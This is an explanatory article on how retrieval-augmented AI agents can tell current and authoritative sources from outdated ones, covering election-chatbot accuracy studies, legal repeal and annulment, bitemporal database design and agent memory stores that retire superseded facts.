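# How retrieval-augmented agents can know which sources are current and authoritative

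## How an agent comes to rely on a rule that no longer applies

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Companies use RAG so that a model can work from their own policies, contracts and manuals, and chatbots with web search use the same idea. It appeals to operators because they can change the model's answers by changing a document instead of retraining the model. But rules change, and the old versions tend to stay in the collection. Unless somebody builds in a check, the search does not distinguish a rule in force from one that a legislature repealed years ago, and the model may follow either with the same confidence.

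### How the search picks a passage

The system begins by cutting each document into chunks, often a few paragraphs long. An embedding model, which is a neural network built for this job, turns each chunk into an embedding: a list of several hundred numbers that works like an arrow pointing in some direction. Training makes the arrows of texts about the same thing point roughly the same way. When a question comes in, the embedding model converts it too, and the system ranks the chunks by how well their arrows line up with the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

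cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which is 1 when question q and chunk d point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. The system then pastes the few best-ranked chunks into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them.

Nothing in that formula refers to time. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days" and says that both versions score almost the same against the question. If all the arrows have length 1 and the two versions have a similarity of c to each other, their scores against any question can differ by at most √(2 − 2c). For two texts that differ in one number, c might be 0.999, which limits the gap to 0.045. Besides, a customer who asks "How long do I have to return a coat?" mentions neither 30 nor 60, because the number is what they want to find out.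 So even an embedding model that represented numbers perfectly would have no basis in the question for scoring one version above the other.

Adding a number such as a year to the question helps less than one would hope. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) reports that 13 embedding models averaged 0.54 retrieval accuracy on numerical details in text, where guessing would give 0.5. The models did best on decimals (0.62) and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers, the form that years take. Splitting documents into chunks makes the problem worse, because the date on the title page, or the sentence announcing that a policy replaces an earlier one, often lands in a different chunk from the rule.

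Xu cites a test by Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst in which standard RAG answered 58% of version-sensitive questions correctly, compared with 90% for a pipeline that tracked versions. In Xu's own test, on an artificial set of 258 embedded policy passages and 138 questions, ranking by cosine similarity alone gave a stale answer 35% of the time. Both tests used questions chosen because they involve competing versions, so the results measure how badly the search does in that situation but not how often the situation arises.

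### From a wrong answer to a wrong act

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a search, an email, a payment or a change to a file. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. The loop continues until the task is done or something stops it.

A stale source, meaning a genuine source that was once correct but no longer applies to the case in hand, does more harm when an agent acts on it than when a chatbot repeats it. If a chatbot gives a voter the registration deadline from the last election, the voter may still check with the election office, or mention the date to a neighbour who knows better. Suppose the voter has instead asked an agent to handle the registration. The agent schedules the form for a day after the real deadline and reports the job as finished, and nobody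 looks at it again until polling day. An agent can also repeat one misreading across thousands of cases before anyone complains, and carry an early error into its later steps.

The contrast between chatbots and agents is sharper with permissions. A chatbot that describes a withdrawn approval as valid has made a factual error, whereas an agent that deletes a customer's records because of that approval has done something nobody authorised. A chatbot's error can also have consequences, but only if a person acts on it.

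### Current is not the same as authoritative

A source is current if it is in force on the date that matters for the case, which need not be today. It is authoritative if the body that issued it has the power to set the rule for that case. People often use "reliable" to mean both, and an agent that checks for only one will make predictable mistakes.

Election rules show the difference between a current source and an authoritative one. In the United States the states run elections, and States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) bases its case for trusting state election websites on that fact. The office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so a change appears there first. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its editors have no power to set a deadline, so an article that somebody corrected this morning may well be current but is not authoritative. An official calendar for the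 2024 election that is still on a secretary of state's website is authoritative but out of date for a voter in 2026, although it would be the right document for a dispute about a ballot cast in 2024. Authority also has a scope, so Michigan's website is not an authoritative source for Ohio's deadline.

In early 2026, States United collected the answers that ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries gave to voter questions. Of the 3,481 links in those answers, 41.5% went to state and local government and 12.3% to Wikipedia. A filter that allowed only government sites would have removed the Wikipedia links but kept the 2024 calendar.

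### How a source loses force

Different fields use different terms for retiring a rule or document, and the terms differ in what remains in effect afterward.

| Fate | What happens | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Amended | A later text changes part of it | The parts that the later text leaves alone |
| Superseded | A later document takes its place, in whole or in part | Any part not replaced, and its hold on earlier cases |
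| Repealed | A legislature abolishes a statute, with or without a successor | Its effect on things done while it was in force |
| Revoked | Someone entitled to do so withdraws a rule, licence or permission | The lawfulness of what people did under it beforehand |
| Expired | An end date set in advance arrives | Its effect during its term |
| Overruled | A court with the power to do so rejects an earlier decision as precedent | The outcome for the original parties |
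| Recalled | A maker or regulator calls back a product, a batch or a manual | Only the uses that the recall notice allows |
| Retracted | A journal withdraws an article that it no longer considers reliable | The text, as a record of what the journal once published |

Expiry differs from the other cases because the document itself can show it. A permit can include its own end date, so an agent that reads the permit and knows today's date can tell whether it has expired. In the other cases, someone else writes the notice later, usually somewhere else, and the old text stays unchanged unless someone goes back and marks it. For example, an agent reading an unmarked copy of a repealed statute can't tell from the text that it was repealed.

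Unlike the rest, retraction and overruling can also undermine a source for the period before the change. A repealed tax rate was correct while it was in force, but a retracted finding may never have been true, and courts usually apply an overruling to cases that are still open, even when the facts are older than the decision. An agent that checks only whether a source was good at the time will handle the tax rate correctly but may get the other two wrong.

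### Five dates, and why "newest" is a poor rule

A policy can have at least five dates: when someone wrote it, when its issuer published it, when it took effect, when it stops applying, and when someone added it to the index the agent searches. Many systems store only one of these and label it "date".

Suppose a shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60. A manager writes the new policy on 2 March and publishes it on 1 June, and it reaches the index on 3 June. It applies to purchases made on or after 1 July. On 10 June, a customer tries to return a coat bought 36 days earlier, on 5 May. An agent that relies on the newest document in the index accepts it, even though the new policy is not yet in force. On 5 August, the agent makes the same mistake with a coat bought 38 days earlier, on 28 June. The new policy is in force by then, but the old one still covers that purchase. In September,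 someone re-imports an archive, which gives the 30-day policy the newest index date, and the agent starts turning away customers who are entitled to refunds.

Xu's proposed system has separate fields for when a passage was created, when it was updated and the period for which it is valid, but its default scoring mixes age with validity. One signal, worth a quarter of the total score, falls to 0.05 when the date in question lies outside the period of validity. Inside that period, the signal starts at 1 and halves with every 30 days of the passage's age, so it drops below 0.05 after about 130 days. A five-month-old rule that is still in force therefore scores lower on this signal than one that expired yesterday. Xu offers the settings as defaults for operators to tune, and stable rules need a different half-life. The mistake is easy to make because age is a fair guide to whether news or chat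 messages still hold. Database researchers avoid it by separating valid time, when a fact holds in the world, from transaction time, when a database stores it as true.

### Voting questions in 2026

The day before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned the study from the consultancy Dewey Digital. The researchers put popular questions from Google's autocomplete, word for word, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were "outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact", according to Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters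 With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In 5.9%, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

That announcement combines outdated and inaccurate answers in one figure, so it does not show how many were outdated. The example in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, is ambiguous in the same way. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, but it may have used an old calendar or made the dates up. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers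 with ones from the website and found them similar.

Another study from the same season, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), does separate outdated answers from other errors. It put 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states to six chatbots in June, with web search switched on. An answer counted as outdated if it presented the last election's logistics or a recently changed law as current guidance. Of the 900 answers in English, 6% were outdated, another 6% were inaccurate in some other way and 16% were incomplete, so about half of the clear errors were outdated answers. The chatbots differed a great deal. DeepSeek relied on past election cycles in 20% of its answers, which would make it responsible for roughly half of all the outdated answers.

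The half-and-half split is not a reliable guide to the NPR figure. De la Fuente and colleagues picked their states partly because the rules there had just changed, which raises the outdated share, and they asked each question only once. It is also hard to separate outdated answers from other errors. Two answers gave election day as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November, which could be a plain mistake or the 2025 date with the year changed. The chatbots cited mostly government sources for these questions, but the mix of sources a chatbot cited had no clear relation to its accuracy.

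Fortune (2024) reported that in early 2024 four of five chatbots wrongly told users that Nevada closes voter registration weeks before election day, although the state had allowed same-day registration since 2019. By contrast, States United found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and in none in early 2026. The improvement is probably real, but the zero somewhat overstates it, because partway through the second round Google began to return only lists of links for many election questions, and these contain no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT meanwhile left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, most consistently in Arizona, where candidates were still filing. States United counted those answers as incomplete, not inaccurate.

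### Four remedies

There are four main views on how to keep an agent from relying on a rule that no longer applies. One is to store with each rule the dates between which it holds, so that the search can filter on them. Another is to track how later authorities affect earlier ones, as lawyers do with a citator, a service that lists the later decisions and laws affecting a case and flags whether it is still safe to rely on. Records managers prefer to take obsolete documents out of use, so that an agent never retrieves them in its ordinary work. The last view is to let the model judge, on the grounds that a capable model given several versions and their dates can work out which one governs.

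These views differ on four questions. Can models detect that a source is out of date? When someone marks a rule or permission as revoked, does anything stop the agent from acting on it? What should an agent do when two bodies with some claim to authority issue conflicting rules? Can anyone trust the information about whether a source is current, which may be missing, wrong or forged?

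## Valid time and transaction time

The first remedy is to store each rule with the dates between which it holds. Database researchers worked out how to do this in the 1980s and concluded that each fact needed more than one pair of dates. People often enter a change weeks after it took effect, and sometimes they later find that they had the date wrong. A database therefore needs one timeline for when each fact was true and another for when the database contained it.

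### From a taxonomy to a standard

By the early 1980s, several groups had proposed adding dates to databases. They used terms such as physical time, registration time, effective time and event time, and defined them slightly differently. In *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases*, Snodgrass and Ahn (1985) clarified the terminology by distinguishing dates that describe the world (valid time) from dates that describe the contents of the database (transaction time).

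In their example, Merrie, an associate professor, becomes a full professor on 1 December 1982, but nobody enters the promotion until 15 December. An ordinary database overwrites "associate" with "full" and keeps no history. A database with only transaction time can show what it contained on 10 December, but it dates the promotion to the 15th, two weeks late. A database with only valid time has the right date, but after the correction it keeps no record that it gave the wrong rank for two weeks. With both times, a user can ask for Merrie's rank on 5 December and get "associate" as of 10 December and "full" as of 20 December. A query that specifies a valid time, a transaction time, or both is called an as-of query.

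Snodgrass and Ahn also allowed for user-defined time, meaning any other date someone wants to store, such as the date printed on a promotion letter. The database stores this date but does not interpret it.

Researchers took longer to agree on the names. In early 1992 they began a joint glossary, which Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues later expanded, and "bitemporal" became the word for a table with both times. *Overview of Existing Terms*, a list of entries from the first edition, defines a bitemporal table as one with exactly one valid time and exactly one transaction time, both supported by the database system. Programmers still meet other names. The slides for a 2019 PGCon talk, *Temporal Databases*, list five rival pairs, including "actual" and "record" time, and the SQL standard uses "application time" and "system time".

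SQL:2011, the 2011 edition of the query language most business databases use, added both timelines to the standard 26 years after the taxonomy. *Temporal Features in SQL:2011* (Kulkarni and Michels, 2012) describes the details. In an application-time table, two date columns record when each row is valid, and users fill in these dates and can correct them. The designer can forbid overlaps, so that a hotel limit cannot have two values on the same day. In a system-versioned table, the database stamps each row from its own clock, keeps the old rows and does not let users rewrite them. A table can have both features, which makes it bitemporal.

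When a query has no date condition, a system-versioned table returns only its current rows, but an application-time table returns the rows for every period. An agent that writes its own queries and omits the date condition therefore gets expired rules from the latter, mixed in with those still in force.

### What current databases support

IBM's Db2 and the open-source database MariaDB offer both kinds of table. Microsoft SQL Server has had system versioning since 2016 but leaves valid time to ordinary date columns. DBTA's *Temporal Tables in SQL Server 2016* gives an example with two columns named "valid_from" and "valid_to", although the database fills them with system time. Anyone who took those names literally would mistake the day of data entry for the day a rule took effect.

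PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, supports valid time only in part. Version 18 added keys that forbid overlapping periods of validity. In a message to the project's mailing list, *Re: SQL:2011 Application Time Update & Delete*, a developer argued that such keys are hard to use without commands that change part of a period. Those commands, which use SQL's FOR PORTION OF clause, were included in test versions of PostgreSQL 19 but were later removed.

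*Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) demonstrates the fault with a racing driver's contract that runs from 2007 to 2013. One user changes the team for 2007 to 2010. Before that change is final, a second user tries to change the team for 2011, and the database makes the second command wait. The first change splits the contract into two rows. When the second command resumes, the row it was waiting for ends in 2010, and it misses the new row for the later years because that row did not exist when the command began. The second command changes nothing and returns no error. An amendment in a store of rules could be lost in the same way.

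Users could avoid the loss by remembering to lock the rows first. Freund raised questions about the code in *FOR PORTION OF code review* (2026) on 10 September. Five days later Peter Eisentraut, another PostgreSQL developer, withdrew the commands. The finished version, announced on 19 November in *PostgreSQL 19 Released!* (PostgreSQL Global Development Group, 2026), does not have them.

An operator can still build a bitemporal table with just four ordinary date columns, as long as the operator's own software splits the rows correctly.

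### A hotel limit, row by row

Bitemporal tables usually store periods as closed-open intervals, so [1 April, 1 May) includes 1 April and excludes 1 May. If one period ends at 1 April and the next starts there, they have no gap or overlap, whether the database measures time in days or milliseconds. With inclusive end dates, a rule that ends on "31 March" can leave most of that day uncovered, because software may read the date as midnight at the start of the day.

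An open upper bound, often written ∞, means in valid time that nobody has recorded an end for the rule, and in transaction time that the row is still part of the database's current record. SQL:2011 does not allow nulls in the start or end column of a period, according to Illuminated Computing's *Survey of SQL:2011 Temporal Features* (2019), so operators who follow the standard enter a stand-in such as 31 December 9999.

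The as-of function picks out rows by both times. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, a design for the memory of AI agents, uses a version of it that amounts to this:

asof(v, s) = all rows with valid_from ≤ v < valid_to and stored_from ≤ s < stored_to

Here v is the day in the world that the question is about, and s is the day whose database contents the agent should use to answer it. For everyday questions, s is today.

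Suppose a company limits hotel bills to $200 a night from 1 January 2025, and a clerk enters the rule on the same day.

| Row | Limit | Valid from | Valid to | Stored from | Stored to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 1 Jan 2025 | ∞ | 1 Jan 2025 | ∞ |

On 10 March 2026 the company publishes a new limit of $150, which applies from 1 April, but nobody adds it to the index until 20 April. If an agent checks on 10 April what the limit was for a stay on 5 April, it gets the old figure of $200, although the $150 limit was already in force. No set of columns can prevent this error, because the new limit is not yet in the index.

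On 20 April the clerk enters the overdue update. The database keeps row 1 with its original valid dates, closes it in transaction time, and adds two rows.

| Row | Limit | Valid from | Valid to | Stored from | Stored to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 1 Jan 2025 | ∞ | 1 Jan 2025 | 20 Apr 2026 |
| 2 | $200 | 1 Jan 2025 | 1 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | ∞ |
| 3 | $150 | 1 Apr 2026 | ∞ | 20 Apr 2026 | ∞ |

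On 5 May the company moves the start of the new limit back to 1 March, and the clerk records the change at once.

| Row | Limit | Valid from | Valid to | Stored from | Stored to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 1 Jan 2025 | ∞ | 1 Jan 2025 | 20 Apr 2026 |
| 2 | $200 | 1 Jan 2025 | 1 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 5 May 2026 |
| 3 | $150 | 1 Apr 2026 | ∞ | 20 Apr 2026 | 5 May 2026 |
| 4 | $200 | 1 Jan 2025 | 1 Mar 2026 | 5 May 2026 | ∞ |
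| 5 | $150 | 1 Mar 2026 | ∞ | 5 May 2026 | ∞ |

The limit returned for a stay on 15 March 2026 depends on the date of the query. On 25 April, asof(15 March, 25 April) returns row 2, so the answer is $200. On 10 May, asof(15 March, 10 May) returns row 5, so the answer is $150. Both answers are correct for the day of the query. If an agent approved a bill of $190 on 25 April, an auditor reviewing it on 10 May can rerun the query with s set to 25 April and see that the agent followed the rule as it stood then.

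With a single "last updated" date in place of the four columns, the $200 policy is dated 1 January 2025 and the $150 policy is dated 20 April, which changes to 5 May after the correction. An agent that always takes the newest policy answers $150 on both days and is wrong on 25 April. An agent that treats the date as the start of validity answers $200 on both days and is wrong on 10 May. The auditor can't recover what the index contained on 25 April in either case. If the update also overwrote the old text, the $200 limit is lost, and nobody can settle a late claim for a stay in February.

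The four columns cannot distinguish a late entry from a retroactive change. The changes of 20 April and 5 May look alike in the table, although a clerk made the first by entering the new limit late, and the second followed the company's decision to backdate it. To tell them apart, an auditor needs the date the issuer acted, which was 10 March for the new limit and 5 May for the backdating. The database does not need these dates to choose a row, so they can be stored in an ordinary column as user-defined time. Without them, a source record cannot show whether an old answer came from a slow index or a retroactive rule.

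### The dates of a law

Statutes have more dates than company policies. A legislature enacts a law on one day. The law enters into force, becoming part of the legal order, on the same day or later. It may start to apply later still, and people don't have to comply with it until then. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entered into force on 24 May 2016 but applied only from 25 May 2018. In 2017, an agent could have correctly found that the regulation was in force and then wrongly told a company that it already had to comply.

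*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a critique of RAG for legal work, notes that the European Legislation Identifier, a standard for describing laws in data, has separate properties for these two dates. The paper treats legal knowledge as bitemporal in the database sense, with transaction time as the moment when the official system recorded the norm. However, an agent usually works from a copy, which has its own transaction time. A statute entered in the official register on Monday can be missing from a company's index until Friday.

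The as-of function takes one valid date, which someone has to choose. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) describes the usual default, which is to apply the version in force when the relevant events happened, even if the dispute comes later. Exceptions include newer provisions that fill a gap or better protect a party's rights. Legislatures often settle the matter with a transitional clause that specifies which cases stay under the old rule. If the hotel policy applied the limit in force on the day of booking, v would be the booking date. Someone who booked in February for 15 March would then keep the $200 limit, even after the backdating.

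A sunset clause ends a law on a date the legislature set in advance, so the valid-to column holds a real date from the start. Legislatures often extend such laws shortly before they lapse. An index that misses the extension will drop a law that still applies, which is the opposite of the usual stale-source error. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice legal questions, includes such cases, some of which depend on whether an extension kept an older instrument in force on a particular boundary date.

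### Repeal for the future and annulment from the start

A single end date doesn't show whether a rule was repealed or annulled. A repeal normally leaves the rule's past effects in place, whereas a court annulment removes the rule from the beginning, as though it had never been valid. Lawyers call the first effect *ex nunc* (from now) and the second *ex tunc* (from then). The two timelines make this difference easy to record. Suppose a $40 permit fee has applied since 1 January 2024, a clerk entered it that day, and it is repealed or annulled on 1 June 2026.

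| What happens on 1 June 2026 | Old row | New row | Fee on 1 March 2025, as of 1 May 2026 | Fee on 1 March 2025, as of 10 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal for the future | Stored until 1 June 2026 | Valid from 1 Jan 2024 to 1 June 2026, stored from 1 June 2026 | $40 | $40 |
| Annulment from the start | Stored until 1 June 2026 | None | $40 | None |

An operator should also add a row after an annulment, with a link to the court's decision. Otherwise, an agent that gets no result cannot tell whether a court struck down the fee or nobody indexed it.

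It is harder to say what becomes of the things people did under the rule. Governatori and Rotolo tried to answer this formally in *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), where "abrogation" means a repeal that normally works for the future. In their example, a 2006 norm counts anyone with an annual income below €5,000 as needy, and a second norm gives needy people a free council house. In 2007, new norms lower the threshold to €3,000 and give needy people medical aid. If the 2006 definition is annulled, all its effects end, and a tenant who earns €4,000 loses the right to the house. If it is abrogated retroactively, jurists may argue that the tenant keeps the house. But they would not count the tenant as needy in 2007, since that would bring medical aid as well. So the rule's direct effect, the status of being needy, can end while an indirect effect, the right to the house, survives.

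Governatori and Rotolo first tried to capture this without dates. They used defeasible logic, a formal system for rules with exceptions, in which a conclusion stands until a stronger rule defeats it. Simply removing a rule from the set works badly for retroactive changes. If a court in May retroactively annuls a rule that held in January, there are two versions of January's law, the one people lived under and the one the court now treats as having applied. A model with a single sequence of legal systems can represent only one of them.

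In the second part of the work, Governatori and Rotolo therefore gave each rule two time stamps. In simplified form, they write

(r : A ⇒ B)ᵗ @ t′

which means that in the version of the legal system that exists at t′, rule r leads from A to B from time t onward. The stamp t runs along a timeline inside one version, and t′ runs along the sequence of versions. A retroactive change leaves the earlier versions alone and alters what the newest version contains about the past, just as rows 4 and 5 did for the hotel limit. The match with a database is close but not exact, because t′ dates the change in the law and transaction time dates its entry into a particular store. For the $150 limit those dates were 10 March and 20 April.

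In this notation, abrogation replaces the rule with a void rule that can produce no further effects, but conclusions already drawn from the original may carry over into the new version. Annulment replaces the rule with an empty one and also removes the conclusions that depended on it. The paper's example uses letters, but it can be restated with the needy tenant. In that version, a low income makes someone needy, a needy person without a home gets a council flat, and council tenants get a cheap bus pass, as do pensioners. If a court annuls the low-income rule, the tenant no longer counts as needy or qualifies for the flat, but a tenant who is also a pensioner keeps the bus pass because the pensioner rule independently supports it.

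A bitemporal table does not record this chain of consequences. It can show that the limit for 15 March is now $150, but not whether the traveller who received $190 on 25 April has to pay back $40. Answering that requires the issuer to decide what happens to claims already paid, and the agent's operator to have recorded which rule each payment relied on.

The journal version, *Changing legal systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2010), kept the two timelines. *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* (Rotolo, 2010), from the same year, softened the claim that nothing simpler would work. It found that, under some restrictions, methods that revise a set of rules can capture significant aspects of annulment and abrogation. Operators who need to explain past decisions still have reason to keep two timelines, whichever view is right, because an audit requires a record of what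 the store contained.

### How official services record versions

Several governments publish point-in-time versions of their laws. On legislation.gov.uk, run by Britain's National Archives, readers can see many Acts as they stood on a chosen date. The EU's legal website, EUR-Lex, offers dated consolidated texts, in which editors have merged a law with its later amendments.

Akoma Ntoso, a format for legislative and judicial documents, has a standard way of recording such versions. It uses XML, which adds machine-readable labels to text. The format separates the work, such as a particular Act, from its expressions, which are the versions of its wording in a given language at a given date. The file for an Act lists events such as enactment, each amendment and repeal, each with a date and a link to the document that caused it. A separate block combines these events into time intervals and can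 mark whether an interval is when the text is in force or when it produces effects. Each article or paragraph can then point to the interval that applies to it. If the start date of an amendment moves, an editor can correct one event, and the date changes for every provision that depends on it. The file can also describe what a later act did to each provision, such as replacing a sentence.

These services mainly track valid time. A page for 1 March 2020 shows the text that the editors now believe was in force on that day. If they have since corrected a mistake, readers cannot always recover what the page showed before. Editors also need time to work amendments into the text, and legislation.gov.uk lists known changes that they have not yet applied. An agent that copies the main text and skips that list will miss those changes.

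According to EUR-Lex, its consolidated texts have no legal effect, so a consolidated text can be current without being authoritative. The authoritative wording is in the original act and the amending acts, as the EU's Official Journal published them. An agent can reasonably use the consolidated text to find the right version and then cite the original and amending acts.

### What the dates leave out

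Legislatures rarely replace a whole law at once, and an amendment may change one paragraph and leave the other ninety alone. An operator who stores one pair of valid dates per document must then either mark the ninety unchanged paragraphs as expired or keep the outdated one marked as current. Storing separate dates for each provision, as Akoma Ntoso allows, solves this when the amendment names the text it replaces. But changes often do not follow paragraph boundaries. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* includes questions about repeals that displace an earlier regime for only part of its subject matter, so the same sentence still applies to some cases but not to others.

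Many rules depend on conditions other than their start and end dates. One example from Governatori and Rotolo is the water restrictions in South East Queensland in January 2007. Odd-numbered houses could water their gardens on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, even-numbered houses on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays, and nobody could at other times. All of these rules were in force at once, so an as-of query for any day that month returns them all. To answer a householder, an agent also needs to know the house number, the day of the week and which rules are exceptions to which. A hotel limit that differs between cities or staff grades raises the same problem. An operator can add columns for such conditions, but only for those that someone foresaw.

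The dates may also be unknown. A law may begin on a day that a minister has yet to choose, or last until an emergency ends. An open upper bound then means only that nobody has recorded an end, and a stand-in like 31 December 9999 makes the law look permanent. Sometimes a later law supersedes an earlier one without mentioning it, for example by setting new tax brackets. Somebody then has to read both laws and decide that the old one has ended before entering its end date.

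Courts can also change what a rule requires without changing its wording. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* argues that the prevailing interpretation of a text is part of the law at a given time, even where it departs from the literal wording. A judgment that narrows a statute leaves its text and dates the same, so a table that tracks only the text won't record the change.

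## Agent stores that retire old versions

In the hotel example, a clerk closed the old rows by hand. An agent that takes in hundreds of emails and notices a day has no clerk to do this, so developers of agent memory (the databases where agents keep facts between tasks) want software to do it. The software has to find the new rule in ordinary prose, work out which stored record it replaces, and close that record. Developers disagree about how much of this a language model should do.

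### One update, step by step

Suppose this notice reaches such a store on 20 April: "From 1 April 2026, we reimburse hotels up to $150 a night." A language model first turns the sentence into the triple (hotel limit, is, $150), which consists of a subject, a relation and a value. The software uses the subject and relation together as the key for finding older records. Yadav (2026), who developed the memory store MemStrata, describes it in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* and includes the prompt for this step. The prompt tells the model to keep the value out of the subject, so that two statements that differ only in their value get the same key.

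The software then looks up the key and finds (hotel limit, is, $200). If the values matched, the notice would only repeat what the store already holds. Since they differ, the dates decide whether the two records conflict. Wang, whose TOKI design supplied the as-of function for the hotel table, defines a contradiction as two facts with the same subject and relation, different values, and valid periods that share at least one instant. With s, r and v for subject, relation and value, that means

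s₁ = s₂, r₁ = r₂, v₁ ≠ v₂ and max(from₁, from₂) < min(to₁, to₂).

The $200 limit runs from 1 January 2025 with no recorded end, and the $150 limit starts on 1 April 2026, so the two periods overlap. If the first notice had included an end date of 1 April 2026, they would not overlap, and neither record would need to change.

To remove the overlap, the software should end the $200 limit on 1 April, when the new limit begins, and keep the old record for as-of queries. Several stores do this only roughly. MemStrata uses the order in which statements arrive instead of their real dates, so it would end the $200 limit on 20 April. For the shop that re-imported its archive, it would wrongly retire the 60-day return policy because the 30-day one arrived last.

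*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) instead describes a store that closes the old version's transaction time when a memory changes but leaves its valid time open. A search by valid time alone can then return both the $200 and the $150 limit for the same night.

Niksarli and Baheti also found that searching by date can miss answers. On eight questions about time, a search of current versions found the answer five times and a search by date only three times. The date search fetched the 100 versions most similar to the question and then discarded those from other periods. It ranked the rest by similarity alone, and the right answer sometimes fell outside the top ten. They suggest reranking the remaining versions by how close they are to the date in question.

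### Who decides that one statement replaces another

Zep, a company that sells memory for agents, gives this decision to a language model. Its open-source engine, Graphiti, stores facts as labelled links between people, things and places. A model compares each new fact with related ones in the store and looks for contradictions (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025, *Zep*). If two contradictory facts overlap in time, Graphiti sets the old one to end when the new one begins. Each fact has four timestamps, which mark the start and end of the same two periods as in the hotel table.

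*Facts*, part of Zep's documentation, gives an example of what a model can contribute. Kendra loves Adidas shoes, then complains that they broke and says she prefers Puma. Zep tries to end the first fact and adds two new ones, that the shoes broke and that she likes Puma. A fixed rule would struggle because people can love two brands at once, and only the complaint shows that Kendra has changed her mind. A model could likewise recognise that "we no longer pay more than $150 for a room" replaces the hotel limit, although the word "limit" doesn't appear in the sentence.

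The model also infers the dates. If a message of 15 May 2025 reads "Bob works at Acme", Zep records that day as the start date, even though Bob may have worked there for years. Similarly, if an email of 20 April gives the hotel limit as $150 without a start date, Zep would record the limit as starting on 20 April. According to the documentation, these dates do not establish that a fact is true.

Yadav prefers a rule that a later statement replaces an earlier one when the two have the same key and different values, partly because similarity scores are a poor guide to replacement. On 98 labelled pairs of statements, contradictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.812 to the original, and restatements had 0.800. Changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does, so no threshold can separate the two groups. Yadav also tested a version of MemStrata that combined similarity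 with a language model's verdict, and it gave the superseded value in 25% to 60% of answers. Those tests used small local models, so they are weak evidence of how a stronger judge would perform.

Another argument for a rule is that it gives the same verdict every time. If a model picks the new fact with probability p, two separate calls give different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9. Wang tested five designs that ask the model again each time, and their verdicts were inconsistent in 17% to 20% of repeated trials. A sixth design, which saved the first verdict and reused it, had no inconsistent verdicts in 245 trials. Wang also proves that, within a formal model of such stores, a system with an inconsistent judge must save its verdicts in this way or an equivalent one. An operator can therefore keep the model and get consistent verdicts, although a saved verdict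 may be wrong.

MemStrata can compare two triples without a model, but it needs one to write them, and the rule works only if that model gives both statements the same key. Both sides therefore rely on a model to read the statements, but they disagree about whether it should also judge what it has read.

Reddy and Challaram (2026) agree with Yadav in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. They used FactConsolidation, a test with numbered facts and an instruction that higher numbers are newer. Even so, the best published system correctly answered only 54% of questions that depend on a single fact, and Zep answered 7%. In Reddy and Challaram's pipeline, a model lists the facts that match the question, then ordinary code picks the one with the highest number. With about 262,000 tokens of facts, the pipeline scored 82% with GPT-4o mini and 93% with GPT-4o.

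*Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026), a revised and retitled version of the paper, separates the two parts of the pipeline. Most of the gain came from listing the candidates first. Using code instead of a model for the final choice added 2 percentage points on average, and nothing at 262,000 tokens. The pipeline had no significant advantage on 45 questions from LongMemEval, a test of long-term chat memory in which the facts are not conveniently numbered. The results therefore give good support for splitting the task in two, but only weak support for using code to make the final choice.

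### Paraphrase, lists and partial amendments

A rule that matches keys fails when the wording varies. One document may produce (hotel limit, is, $200) and another (maximum room rate, is capped at, $150). The keys differ, so the software does not connect the two, and both stay active. Yadav found that extraction gave usable keys for about 97% of template sentences in one test, but for only about 44% of cases in freer prose. On the freer prose, MemStrata scored 0.62, while ordinary retrieval with a language model re-ranking the results scored 0.74. Yadav left that test out of the main results because it measures extraction more than replacement, but an operator with a folder of real policies has to worry about extraction. Looking for opposed wording does not solve the problem either. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a detector that does this found only 18% of the conflicts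 in sets of personal memories.

Lists cause the opposite error. In Wang's main example, one writer records that Alice's medication is penicillin and a later one records amoxicillin. Under TOKI's definition these records contradict each other, as would records of any two drugs for overlapping periods. But many patients take several drugs at once, and a store that applied the definition strictly would retire the record of the first drug when a doctor added a second. A company's list of approved suppliers has the same problem.

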